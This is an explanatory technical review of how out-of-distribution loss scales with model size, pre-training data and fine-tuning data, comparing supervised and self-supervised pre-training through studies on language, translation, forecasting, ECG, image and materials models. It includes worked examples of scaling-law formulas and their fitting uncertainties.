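# How out-of-distribution loss scales, and when self-supervised pre-training transfers better than supervised pre-training

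## Pre-training, unfamiliar test data and scaling curves

Pre-training means training a neural network on one large dataset, such as web text, photographs or hospital recordings, before using it on other data or for another purpose. The people who use the network afterwards often have far fewer examples of their own, and they hope that much of what it learned will carry over. Researchers call this transfer, and the final use the target task or, often, the "downstream" task.

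A network's loss is a number that rises as its predictions get worse. A scaling curve plots that loss against the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the amount of pre-training data. Most published curves show in-distribution (ID) loss, which is measured on held-out examples of the pre-training data using the pre-training objective. Users care more about out-of-distribution (OOD) loss, which is measured on data or a task that differs from pre-training. Whether the two losses fall together or diverge depends partly on where the training targets came from.

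### Labels, and targets made from the data

The early layers of a network turn an input into features, a list of numbers that describes it, and the last layer turns those features into a prediction. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a network trained on handwritten English letters. Someone could adapt it to German by training only a new last layer for the German alphabet, or by also training the feature layers, starting from their English values. Both methods assume that features useful for one alphabet are useful for another.

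In supervised pre-training, a network learns features by predicting labels that come from outside the data, usually from people. The network takes an example and outputs a probability for each possible label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, pre-trained networks this way on CODE, a collection of 2.3 million electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The networks predicted which of six rhythm and conduction abnormalities experts had marked on each trace.

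Self-supervised pre-training needs no annotators because the targets come from the data itself. In next-token prediction, the objective behind most language models, the network takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is again cross-entropy, averaged over positions. After "London is the biggest city in", a good network puts most of its probability on words such as "England". Hanada points out that continuing text accurately takes a lot of background knowledge, which is why such a simple task can produce useful features.

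Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the network to restore it from the context on both sides. Li and colleagues cut each ECG trace into heartbeats, hid some of them, and trained the network to pick the missing ones from a fixed codebook of heartbeat shapes. The cross-entropy loss covers only the hidden positions.

Contrastive matching trains a network on pairs of views, such as two crops of one photograph, without hiding any of the input. The network turns each view into a feature vector, and the loss is low when vectors from the same record are close together and vectors from different records are far apart. In the ECG experiments, two adjacent stretches of one recording formed a matching pair, and recordings from other patients in the same training batch served as the non-matches. The method only works if randomly paired records differ. Hanada notes that it breaks down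 on handwritten digits, where about one random pair in ten shows the same digit twice.

Cross-entropy over six diagnoses, cross-entropy over a heartbeat codebook and a score for matching pairs measure different things, so ID losses cannot be meaningfully compared across these objectives. Comparing supervised and self-supervised pre-training requires evaluating both kinds of network on the same test.

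### Three measurements that share a name

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) loosely. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) describes OOD generalization as a range of concepts from domain adaptation to adversarial training. Papers on scaling curves use "OOD" for at least three different measurements.

OOD loss can be measured by keeping the pre-training objective and changing only the inputs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens from their own text collection. They scored its next-token predictions on the separate parts of The Pile, a public collection that includes legal texts, scientific papers and old books. This required no new labels or further training, so ID and OOD loss remain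 closely related. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that a very large training set may already contain some of the test text, which would make the score look better than it should.

Many image studies instead keep the task fixed and change how the inputs look. Naganuma and colleagues further trained 100 pre-trained image models on labelled pictures in some styles, then tested them on a style they had left out. In one of their datasets, the styles are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven object classes. In another, the images come from five hospitals. "Out-of-distribution" here means unfamiliar relative to the labelled pictures used for the further training. The pre-training images may have contained something similar, so Naganuma and colleagues kept models pre-trained on the largest web collections out of their main comparison. They also report error rates and accuracy,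 whereas a scaling study would report loss.

In the remaining usage, OOD loss is the loss on a new labelled task. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of their pre-trained ECG features for each of eleven further datasets and measured its loss there. Some of those datasets are labelled with ordinary ECG diagnoses, close to the six labels in CODE. Others are labelled with things CODE's labels don't cover, such as structural heart disease or the patient's sex. This kind of OOD loss depends on the new labels and the added classifier as well as on the pre-trained network.

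A network can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. A language model may predict legal text accurately while its features work poorly for classifying legal disputes, and an image classifier may recognise sketched dogs but be useless for grading tumours. A claim that "OOD loss scales" is therefore incomplete without a description of what changed between pre-training and the test.

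### Zero-shot scoring, probes and fine-tuning

One option is zero-shot scoring, which tests the pre-trained network with no training on the target task. This works for a language model tested on new text, or an image classifier tested on new pictures of the classes it already predicts. A contrastive network cannot be tested this way on diagnosis, because it has no output that corresponds to a diagnosis.

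A linear probe supplies the missing output. The researcher freezes the pre-trained network and trains a single linear layer on the features it produces for labelled target examples. According to *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), this measures whether the relevant information is linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum of the features is enough to recover it. The same study also trains a small network with one hidden layer on the frozen features, which can pick up information that a weighted sum misses. For example, suppose that two features each take the value +1 or −1, and that the correct label depends only on whether they agree. No weighted sum of the features separates the classes, so the linear probe would fail, but a network with a hidden layer can solve the problem easily.

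How a probe gathers the features also affects its score. *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) compares a linear classifier on one summary vector with a light attention layer, which learns to weight the features from all positions in the input. The pre-trained network stays frozen in both cases, so any difference between the scores comes from the probe.

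Fine-tuning continues to train the pre-trained weights on the target task. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* treats fine-tuning as a measure of how good a starting point the weights are. Features that look poor under a probe may need only a small adjustment, and fine-tuning with plenty of labelled target data can remove differences that a probe would have shown. The ranking of two pre-training methods can therefore depend on whether they are evaluated by probing or fine-tuning.

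Each evaluation also needs its own control. The time-series study compares a probe on pre-trained features with the same probe on a frozen, randomly initialised network, and compares fine-tuning with training the same architecture from scratch. Without these controls, a good score may reflect an easy task or a large labelled dataset.

### The joint scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the formula that most of this literature now uses to describe how loss depends on scale:

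L(N,D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

- L is the test loss, either ID or OOD.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of pre-training examples (tokens for text, recordings for ECGs).
- E is the loss floor, which the curve approaches as N and D grow without limit.
- A and B set how large the two removable parts of the loss are.
- α is the model-size exponent and β is the data exponent. They set how fast those parts shrink.

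In next-token prediction, E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The A term is the loss added by using a network with only N parameters, and the B term is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The excess loss is L − E.

If data is not a constraint, multiplying the parameter count N by k multiplies the excess loss by k^(−α). In an example from Li and colleagues, a tenfold increase in parameters leaves about 50% of the excess loss when α = 0.3 and about 79% when α = 0.1. Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the excess loss takes a 2^(1/α)-fold increase in scale, which is about tenfold for an exponent of 0.3 and 1,024-fold for an exponent of 0.1.

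Increasing model size reduces excess loss less when data is limited. In the original Chinchilla fit, α is about 0.34, so ten times the parameters should cut the A term to 46% of its value but leave the B term unchanged. At Chinchilla's own size, the fitted formula gives about 0.09 for the A term and 0.14 for the B term, so a model ten times larger, trained on the same data, would still have about 80% of the excess loss. Plotted against N, the loss would flatten well above E, and someone who looked only at that plot could easily mistake a shortage of data for the floor. Researchers call it saturation when performance on a target task flattens while model size, data or pre-training performance still grows, but one cannot identify the cause from the flat stretch alone.

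The formula is convenient but has known weaknesses. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) points out that it does not let N and D interact. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the Chinchilla data with a separate curve over D for each model size and cut the squared error to about a sixth. The improvement comes partly from having more fitted parameters, but the fitted data exponent also varied between roughly 0.3 and 0.6 across model sizes. Zhao and Ren stress that a power law covers only a middle range, between a plateau at very small scale and the floor at very large scale, and that a change of distribution can alter both the floor and the exponent. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, add that exponents can depend on how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may be an artifact of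 overly constrained fits. An exponent measured on the pre-training distribution therefore does not, by itself, predict the exponent on a target task.

### Why the floor is uncertain

Researchers have to infer E from how the loss curve bends, usually using models whose loss is still above E. A curve with a low E and a small exponent can look almost the same over the measured range as one with a high E and a large exponent.

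When a model's loss L is close to the floor E, a small error in E causes a large relative error in the excess loss, L − E. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the Chinchilla training runs from the coloured points in a published figure and refitted the scaling formula to 240 of them. The estimated floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. At Chinchilla's size, the two fits differ by only about 3% on loss (1.92 against 1.97), but the excess loss falls from 0.23 to 0.16. Such errors affect predictions of transfer because the usual way of predicting OOD loss from ID loss relates their excess losses, so it requires estimates of both floors.

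The early stop also made the original fit look more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval 0.001 wide for the exponent relating the best model size to the computing budget, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later repeated the fit with 115 points read from the same paper and obtained an interval more than forty times as wide.

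Better curve-fitting software removes only part of the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. The curves gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the difference came from poor optimization in the standard procedure, but in a synthetic example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible score still differed about 75-fold. These are extrapolations to 300 times the largest run, and curves that fit the same points must agree much better near those points.

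Leaving out the floor, E, is worse. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six Pythia language models with and without it, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. A formula without a floor fits the bend in the curve as slow improvement, which makes the exponent too small. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) sets the floor to the lowest observed loss when its runs do not allow a proper fit. That gives the best model an excess loss of exactly zero, which no power law reaches at finite size.

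### Slope and level

An exponent describes how fast a curve falls, but not how high it lies. In the invented example below, data is unlimited and all three methods have the same target task. At the starting size of one million parameters, the method with the shallow curve has an excess loss of 0.4, and the two with steep curves each have 0.8.

| Parameters | Shallow (exponent 0.1, floor 0.2) | Steep (exponent 0.3, floor 0.2) | Steep with high floor (exponent 0.3, floor 0.5) |
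|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 10 million | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 million | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With equal floors, the steep method overtakes the shallow one at 32 million parameters. Experiments that stop at ten million parameters would not show this crossover. If the steep method has the higher floor, it never catches up, even though its exponent is three times as large.

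*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that learn to restore corrupted text, and finds that they have similar scaling exponents to next-token models but a higher loss floor. A table of exponents alone would make the two approaches look interchangeable. Li and colleagues therefore report their ECG models' exponents separately from the OOD losses the models reached. A hospital choosing a model of a given size needs the losses, and a laboratory deciding whether to build a larger one also needs the exponents.

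## How loss on unfamiliar data falls with model size, pre-training data and fine-tuning data

In zero-shot tests on new text, translations and forecasts, out-of-distribution loss usually falls with scale along much the same curve as in-distribution loss. When a model is fine-tuned, the value of extra pre-training depends on how much target data is available and how well the pre-training suits that data.

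### Language models on other text

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained next-token models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured the models' loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a much broader scrape of the web. On each collection, loss fell as a power of the parameter count, with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2 (about 0.076). Their formula includes no minimum loss, so the exponent applies to the whole loss, and a model with ten times the parameters has 84% of the loss.

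The loss on the other texts was slightly higher than on WebText2, and the gap grew very slowly with model size. Kaplan and colleagues also compared one large model, at points throughout its training, with models that had finished training. Models with equal loss on WebText2 had about equal loss on the other texts, however long they had trained, so ID loss was enough to predict OOD loss in this experiment.

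This was a fairly easy test of transfer because books, encyclopedia articles and web pages overlap a good deal with what people link to on Reddit, and the objective stayed the same. The OOD curves cover only model size, so they do not show how OOD loss changes with more pre-training text.

### Translation models with more training data

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences, such as an English sentence and its German translation. This is supervised training because the German sentence is a label supplied separately from the English input, although the model still predicts the translation token by token and has a cross-entropy loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) varied the size of such models and found that one formula fitted the loss on all their test sets, which came from several domains.

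Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, varied the data instead, from 500,000 to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. For a model of fixed size they fitted

L(D) = a·(1/D + C)^γ

Here D is the number of sentence pairs, a sets the overall level, and C is smaller for larger models. When 1/D is much larger than C, the loss is limited mainly by the amount of data and falls as D^(−γ). When 1/D is much smaller than C, the model is too small to benefit much from more data, and the loss settles towards a·C^γ. The change happens at around D = 1/C, so a larger model can use more data before its curve flattens. The fitted γ was between 0.25 and 0.28, so ten times the data cuts the loss to a little over half while data is the main limit.

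Bansal and colleagues tested one of these models, with six encoder and six decoder layers, on 14 OOD test sets of web text, news, patents and Wikipedia articles. The formula fitted all of them, and most had similar exponents, which makes the relation between ID and OOD loss nearly a straight line. The researchers could not explain why the exponents were similar for such different texts. They estimated that random variation of 2% in the loss produces a standard deviation of about 0.02 in the exponent, so small differences between test sets could be due to chance.

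The test sets differed in subject and in how they were made. Some started from English sentences translated into German, and others from German sentences translated into English. According to Bansal and colleagues, the earlier study of model size had found that these two groups behave very differently as models grow. Bansal and colleagues found no systematic difference between them as the data grew. Adding parameters and adding data can therefore affect OOD loss differently, even on the same test sets.

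Filtering the training data or adding random noise to it moved the loss curves up or down but hardly changed the exponent. But when another translation model had produced the English halves of the training pairs, the exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19. Halving the loss would then take about 38 times the data, compared with 12 times for human-made pairs. Using a larger model to produce the English sentences lowered the curve but left the exponent at 0.19.

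### Forecasting models and their architectures

In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) used self-supervised pre-training to teach networks of about a thousand to a hundred million parameters to forecast time series from their past values. The pre-training data contained 17 billion time points from areas such as transport, climate and energy. They measured in-distribution performance on held-out parts of this data and out-of-distribution performance on series from separate forecasting benchmarks, without fine-tuning.

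They reported two main scores. Negative log-likelihood is the networks' training loss, the counterpart of cross-entropy for continuous values. Mean absolute percentage error is the average distance between the forecast and the true value, as a percentage of the true value.

As the networks grew, negative log-likelihood fell at about the same rate on ID and OOD data, staying higher on OOD data by a roughly constant amount. With more pre-training data, it fell faster on ID data than on OOD data. Percentage error fell faster on OOD data, whether parameters, computing power or data increased. Doubling the pre-training data reduced percentage error to about 90% of its earlier value on OOD data and 97% on ID data. Yao and colleagues conclude that scaling helps more on unfamiliar data, but their results support this only for percentage error.

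Averages also hid differences between datasets. On three of the OOD datasets, including daily births in the United States, performance stayed poor until the network reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Networks needed about three million parameters to beat exponential smoothing, a classical forecasting method, on OOD data, so smaller ones were not worth pre-training for unfamiliar series.

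Architecture mattered more for ID data than for OOD data. Yao and colleagues compared encoder-only networks, in which each position can use information from every other, with decoder-only networks, in which each position can use information only from earlier ones. The two scaled about equally well on OOD data, but the encoder-only networks did slightly better on ID data. They then trained two published designs, Moirai and Chronos, on the same collection. Moirai, which builds on the encoder-only design, had lower ID loss than the plain version, but its OOD loss fell more slowly with size, and the plain network overtook it. Chronos did slightly better than a plain decoder-only network on ID data and worse on OOD data. A developer who chose between either published design and its plain counterpart by ID loss alone would therefore have picked the worse one for unfamiliar series, at least at larger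 sizes.

In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasting models released by other groups on 23 forecasting tasks. They measured each model's error relative to a simple forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. Increasing model size reduced error more when the input history was longer. According to the fitted formula, ten times the parameters reduces the error by 2.9% when the input has 1,024 past values, and by 3.8% when it has 8,192.

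To test the formula, Dai and colleagues refitted it without Toto 2.0, a family of five models from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The refitted formula predicted the family's errors, averaged over forecast lengths, to within 1.1% for inputs of 2,048 values and 1.5% for inputs of 4,096. This accuracy is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because the formula predicts a total improvement of only about 9% from the smallest model to the largest. For individual combinations of model, input length and forecast length, its predictions were off by 11.5% on average, which is more than the predicted gain from size.

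### Measuring transfer in characters of code

Once fine-tuning is allowed, a loss value alone does not show how much pre-training contributed. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the contribution as an amount of data. They pre-trained language models on 24 billion characters of mostly English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and measured next-token loss on held-out Python. Both stages were self-supervised. Their measurement has four steps:

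1. Train models of a given size from scratch on different amounts of Python, and plot loss against the number of characters.
2. Fine-tune a pre-trained model of the same size on D_F characters of Python, and record its loss.
3. Find the point on the from-scratch curve with the same loss, and read off how many characters it took. Call this D_E.
4. Subtract the Python that the pre-trained model actually saw. The difference, D_T = D_E − D_F, is the effective data transferred.

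D_T is thus the amount of extra Python that a model without pre-training would have needed to do equally well. Hernandez and colleagues found that a power law in both model size and fine-tuning data fitted it well:

D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions, and data is measured in characters. The formula applies when target data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues defined as at most a tenth of the Python needed to bring a model of that size within about 1% of its best possible loss.

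For example, suppose a model with 40 million parameters is fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Raising 300,000 to the power 0.18 gives 9.7, and raising 40 million to the power 0.38 gives 774. Multiplying both by 19,000 gives about 142 million. Pre-training on English therefore helps as much as 142 million characters of Python would, which is about 475 times the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues measured roughly 1,000 times for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single model, even though it follows the trend over four orders of magnitude in model size.

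The formula gives the following values when either the fine-tuning data or the model is ten times larger.

| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) | Ratio D_T/D_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,140 |

Fine-tuning on ten times as much Python increases D_T only 1.5-fold, so pre-training multiplies the effective amount of Python by a smaller factor when the fine-tuning set is larger. Using ten times as many parameters increases D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as using a hundred times as much Python. When the amount of Python was small and fixed, models without pre-training soon stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models kept improving, though more slowly than with plenty of Python.

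Some of the apparent transfer could have come from Python hidden in the English text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on Python amounting to 0.3% of their pre-training text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed in a further 0.3% of Python. If hidden Python explained the transfer, this should have doubled the effective data, which instead increased 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the effect was transfer from English.

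They also pre-trained models on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. The exponent on model size stayed at 0.38, the exponent on fine-tuning data fell from 0.18 to 0.096, and the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000. In the example above, pre-training on the mixture would be equivalent to about 545 million characters of Python, nearly four times as much as pre-training on English alone. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a smaller exponent on fine-tuning data means the pre-training and fine-tuning distributions are closer, and that the exponent on model size depends on the architecture and the target. The evidence for both ideas comes from two pre-training mixtures and one target language.

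### When pre-training hurts

With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than when first pre-trained on English. Small pre-trained models still did worse even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a from-scratch model needs to come within about 1% of its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that the pre-trained weights seem to be a starting point from which training cannot recover.

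The formula for D_T cannot describe this case, because it always gives a positive number. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings chosen for English text and did little to adapt them to fine-tuning, so better settings might remove some of the harm. They thought large models might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about extending the formula from small target datasets to large ones.

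The formula also leaves out the amount of pre-training data, which Hernandez and colleagues did not vary. It can estimate how much an existing pre-trained model helps, but not whether pre-training on more text would be better than collecting more Python code.

### The transfer-gap law

In *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of pre-training data. They pre-trained image networks on computer-rendered scenes, which the rendering program labels automatically, and then fine-tuned them on photographs. The pre-training was supervised, and its task usually differed from the fine-tuning task.

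In early experiments, they noticed that the two amounts of data had different effects. Error kept falling as a power of the number of fine-tuning photographs, however many rendered scenes the network had seen. With more rendered scenes and a fixed number of photographs, error fell and then levelled off. Pre-training therefore seemed to act on the coefficient in front of the fine-tuning curve, and to lower that coefficient only to some limit. With a floor added, this gives

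L(p,f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

- p is the amount of pre-training data and f the amount of fine-tuning data.
- A·p^(−α) is the part of the coefficient that more pre-training can remove.
- G is the transfer gap, the part that remains however much pre-training data there is.
- β sets how fast fine-tuning data reduces what is left.
- E is the loss floor on the target task.

The exponents α and β describe two kinds of data here. In the joint law, α belonged to model size.

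Mikami and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error with the same form, for a simplified two-layer network trained on regression. In their analysis, fine-tuning updates the whole network, so enough target data can correct what pre-training got wrong, and the effects of the pre-training and target datasets multiply. Earlier theory mostly assumed that part of the network stays frozen, so errors in that part remain after any amount of fine-tuning, and the effects of the two datasets add.

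In their main experiments, Mikami and colleagues fine-tuned on small, fixed sets of about 12,000 images for classification, 1,000 for object detection and 200 for labelling every pixel. They pre-trained on four tasks with up to 64,000 rendered scenes, and in a few cases 1.28 million. Their curves fitted well for most combinations of tasks, but show errors derived from accuracy and similar scores, not loss. The fits were also unstable enough that they had to use the same value for one coefficient throughout.

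Across five networks with 18 to 152 layers, the gap shrank roughly as a power of model size. Rendering scenes with more objects and with varied lighting and backgrounds also reduced the gap, although error then fell more slowly with each additional scene. Adding realistic textures to the objects increased the gap. Mikami and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to recognise objects by texture and neglected their shapes, which would have been more useful on photographs.

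If the curve is flat and the gap accounts for nearly all the remaining error, rendering another million similar scenes will not help, and it is better to change the scenes or use a larger network. A large gap may also be one reason transfer from supervised image models stops improving.

### Fitted gaps for a language model

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the same law to self-supervised pre-training on text. Barnett took 15 copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model, saved at different points in pre-training, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of text, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, for each of five target datasets. In the fits, p is the number of pre-training steps, each of about two million tokens. The last copy had completed 143,000 steps.

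The table gives the fitted gap with its 95% interval, and the value of A·p^(−α) at the last copy.

| Target data | Gap G | A·p^(−α) after 143,000 steps | β | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 (2.34–3.05) | 0.05 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 (0.95–1.98) | 0.10 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 (0.44–0.86) | 0.13 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 (0.52–0.60) | 0.01 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
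| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 (0.00–0.17) | 0.04 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

The encyclopedia consists of computer-generated biographies from an invented world, so the model could not have learned its facts from any amount of web text. By the end of pre-training, the removable part is only 2% of the coefficient, and the gap is the other 98%. For the mathematics papers, the removable part is still about a fifth of the coefficient.

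The options for someone with 500 tokens of target text and the fully trained Pythia model show the effect of a large gap. These values come from Barnett's fitted constants.

| Change | Loss reduction, encyclopedia | Loss reduction, mathematics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Double the pre-training | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Pre-train without limit | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Double the target text to 1,000 tokens | 0.100 | 0.006 |

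On the encyclopedia, 500 more tokens of target text reduce the loss more than four times as much as unlimited pre-training would. On the mathematics papers, doubling the pre-training reduces the loss about twice as much as doubling the target text. Doubling the pre-training helps by similar amounts on both, but target text helps much more on the encyclopedia. This is because fine-tuning shrinks the whole coefficient, including the gap, and the coefficient is much larger on the encyclopedia.

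At any scale, a 1% increase in target data reduces excess loss by about β%. A 1% increase in pre-training data reduces it by about α% times the removable share of the coefficient, which shrinks as pre-training continues. For the encyclopedia, the two effects are equal after about 5,600 pre-training steps, or 4% of Pythia's total. For the mathematics papers, they would be equal only after about 576,000 steps, four times Pythia's total. The choice between target data and pre-training data also depends on prices, because a token written by an expert may cost far more than a token from the web. Barnett's budget calculation includes these prices, and the best share to spend on target data rises with the transfer gap.

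The gap G doesn't simply measure how different two datasets are. The cat genome looks nothing like English, yet its gap is smaller than that of a statistics textbook. Barnett's explanation is that the genome is largely unpredictable to the model, as its high floor shows, so there is little to learn and little that pre-training can leave unlearned. The Enron emails were part of Pythia's pre-training data, yet their gap is larger than that of mathematics papers written afterwards. G is also the excess loss left at a single token of target data, and β varies between datasets, so differences in excess loss can change with more target data. With unlimited pre-training, the excess loss at 1,000 tokens would be about 0.11 on both the genome and the mathematics papers, although the genome's G is three times as large.

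The fine-tuning sets were also tiny. The largest had 1,100 tokens, about two pages of text, which is too little to determine where the loss would level off with plenty of target data. The 95% interval for the encyclopedia's floor runs from 0.05 to 0.81. When Barnett fitted the law to part of the encyclopedia data, a version with no floor predicted the rest equally well. The fits support the claim that more pre-training soon stopped helping on the encyclopedia, but they are little evidence of what would happen for a company with a million documents of its own. Barnett also used only one model size, so it remains unknown whether larger language models have smaller gaps, as larger image networks did.

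### Tests since 2025

Most of the newer fine-tuning tests use supervised pre-training. Dai and colleagues studied self-supervised forecasting models, but their scaling law describes models used without fine-tuning. The main evidence on fine-tuning after self-supervised pre-training is still the work on English and Python and the work on Pythia.

Li and colleagues tested the effective-data formula on ECG networks they had pre-trained to predict diagnoses. Pre-training reduced the amount of target data needed on all six tasks. On three tasks with similar diagnostic standards, the exponents on fine-tuning data were 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for transfer from English to Python. An exponent above 1 means that the factor by which pre-training multiplies the fine-tuning data grows as the fine-tuning set grows, the reverse of what Hernandez and colleagues found. At 2.59, doubling the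 fine-tuning data would multiply the effective data transferred by six.

One possible explanation is the way D_T is measured. Where the from-scratch curve is almost flat, a slightly lower loss corresponds to a great deal more data, so small errors in the loss become large errors in D_T. Hernandez and colleagues gave this as a reason their own estimates became unreliable when Python data was plentiful. The two groups also interpret the exponent in opposite ways. Hernandez and colleagues take a small value as a sign of closely related data, while Li and colleagues take a large value as a sign of efficient transfer. Until someone resolves this, the exponent is a poor measure of how related two datasets are.

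Researchers also disagree about the form of the transfer-gap law. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small image Transformers, with 2.5 to 38 million parameters, on labelled images. They varied model size and the amounts of pre-training and fine-tuning data, then fitted a sum of separate power laws, one for each, plus a floor. Pre-training data had the largest effect on performance on the target task, and fine-tuning data had the smallest.

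Mikami and colleagues proposed that the effects of pre-training data and fine-tuning data on loss multiply. If so, the difference in loss between two networks that differ only in their amount of pre-training data shrinks towards zero as both receive more target data. If the effects add instead, the difference stays the same. This matters most to people with a lot of target data, who would gain from better pre-training if the effects add but hardly at all if they multiply. An experiment could settle the question by fine-tuning such a pair of networks on datasets of widely varying sizes.

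The broadest test of whether the gap leaves room for improvement comes from materials science, where researchers can simulate the properties of many substances but have few laboratory measurements. *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (2024) reports three tasks in which error on real polymers and inorganic materials fell as a power of the number of simulated examples. *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025) extends this to all 2,623 pairings of 43 simulated properties with 61 target properties. Only 635 pairings, about a quarter, showed notable scaling, including strong results for 13 properties that researchers had both simulated and measured. More simulated data helps reliably when the simulation computes the property being predicted, and much less often otherwise.

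The choice of pre-training data can also change how best to spend a computing budget on the target task. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, studied this using jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They pre-trained networks to classify simulated jets, varying which jets were included but keeping the total at about 25.6 million. They then fine-tuned networks of 12 sizes to identify which of ten sources had produced a jet, and worked out the best combination of network size and amount of fine-tuning data for each computing budget.

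Without pre-training, the best use of a tenfold larger budget is a network about 3.3 times as large and three times as much data. Pre-training on ordinary jets from quarks and gluons lowered the loss but barely changed this balance. These jets have a single core, whereas most classes in the target task have two or more. When the pre-training data also included simulated jets with several cores, the best use of a tenfold larger budget became a network 1.7 times as large and six times as much data. Uslu and colleagues suggest that good pre-trained features partly replace parameters, so a smaller network is enough.

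This richer pre-training lowered the loss at every network size, even with tens of millions of fine-tuning examples. Pre-training therefore does not always harm small networks when target data is plentiful, although it did when Hernandez and colleagues pre-trained on English and fine-tuned on Python. The richer collections were both more varied and closer to the target task, and Uslu and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

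## Predicting out-of-distribution loss from in-distribution loss

Kaplan and colleagues found that language models with the same loss on text like their training data also had about the same loss on books and Wikipedia. If this holds more widely, a developer can measure ID loss, which is easy, and use a curve to predict OOD loss. Later work tested this on more distant targets, such as computer code and school science questions. The two losses usually follow a curve there too, but it is often not a straight line, and it depends on the pre-training data.

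### Combining two scaling laws

ID loss and OOD loss both depend on the size of the same model. With unlimited pre-training data, the joint scaling law gives

L_ID − E_ID = A·N^(−α_ID)

L_OOD − E_OOD = A′·N^(−α_OOD)

Solving the first equation for N and putting the result into the second removes model size altogether:

L_OOD = K·(L_ID − E_ID)^κ + E_OOD

- κ, the transfer exponent, equals α_OOD/α_ID. It is 1 when both excess losses shrink at the same rate as the model grows.
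- K equals A′/A^κ and sets the height of the curve above its floor.
- E_OOD is the OOD loss that a model would approach with unlimited size and unlimited pre-training data.

This is called a shifted power law, because it is an ordinary power law once each loss has its floor subtracted.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed this law for language models. They also had to deal with models that differ in both size and data. In the Chinchilla formula, the excess loss is a sum of two terms, and raising a sum to the power κ does not give another sum of the same kind. They therefore used a slightly different formula:

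L(N,D) = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

Raising this excess loss to the power κ multiplies both α and β by κ and leaves the form of the equation unchanged.

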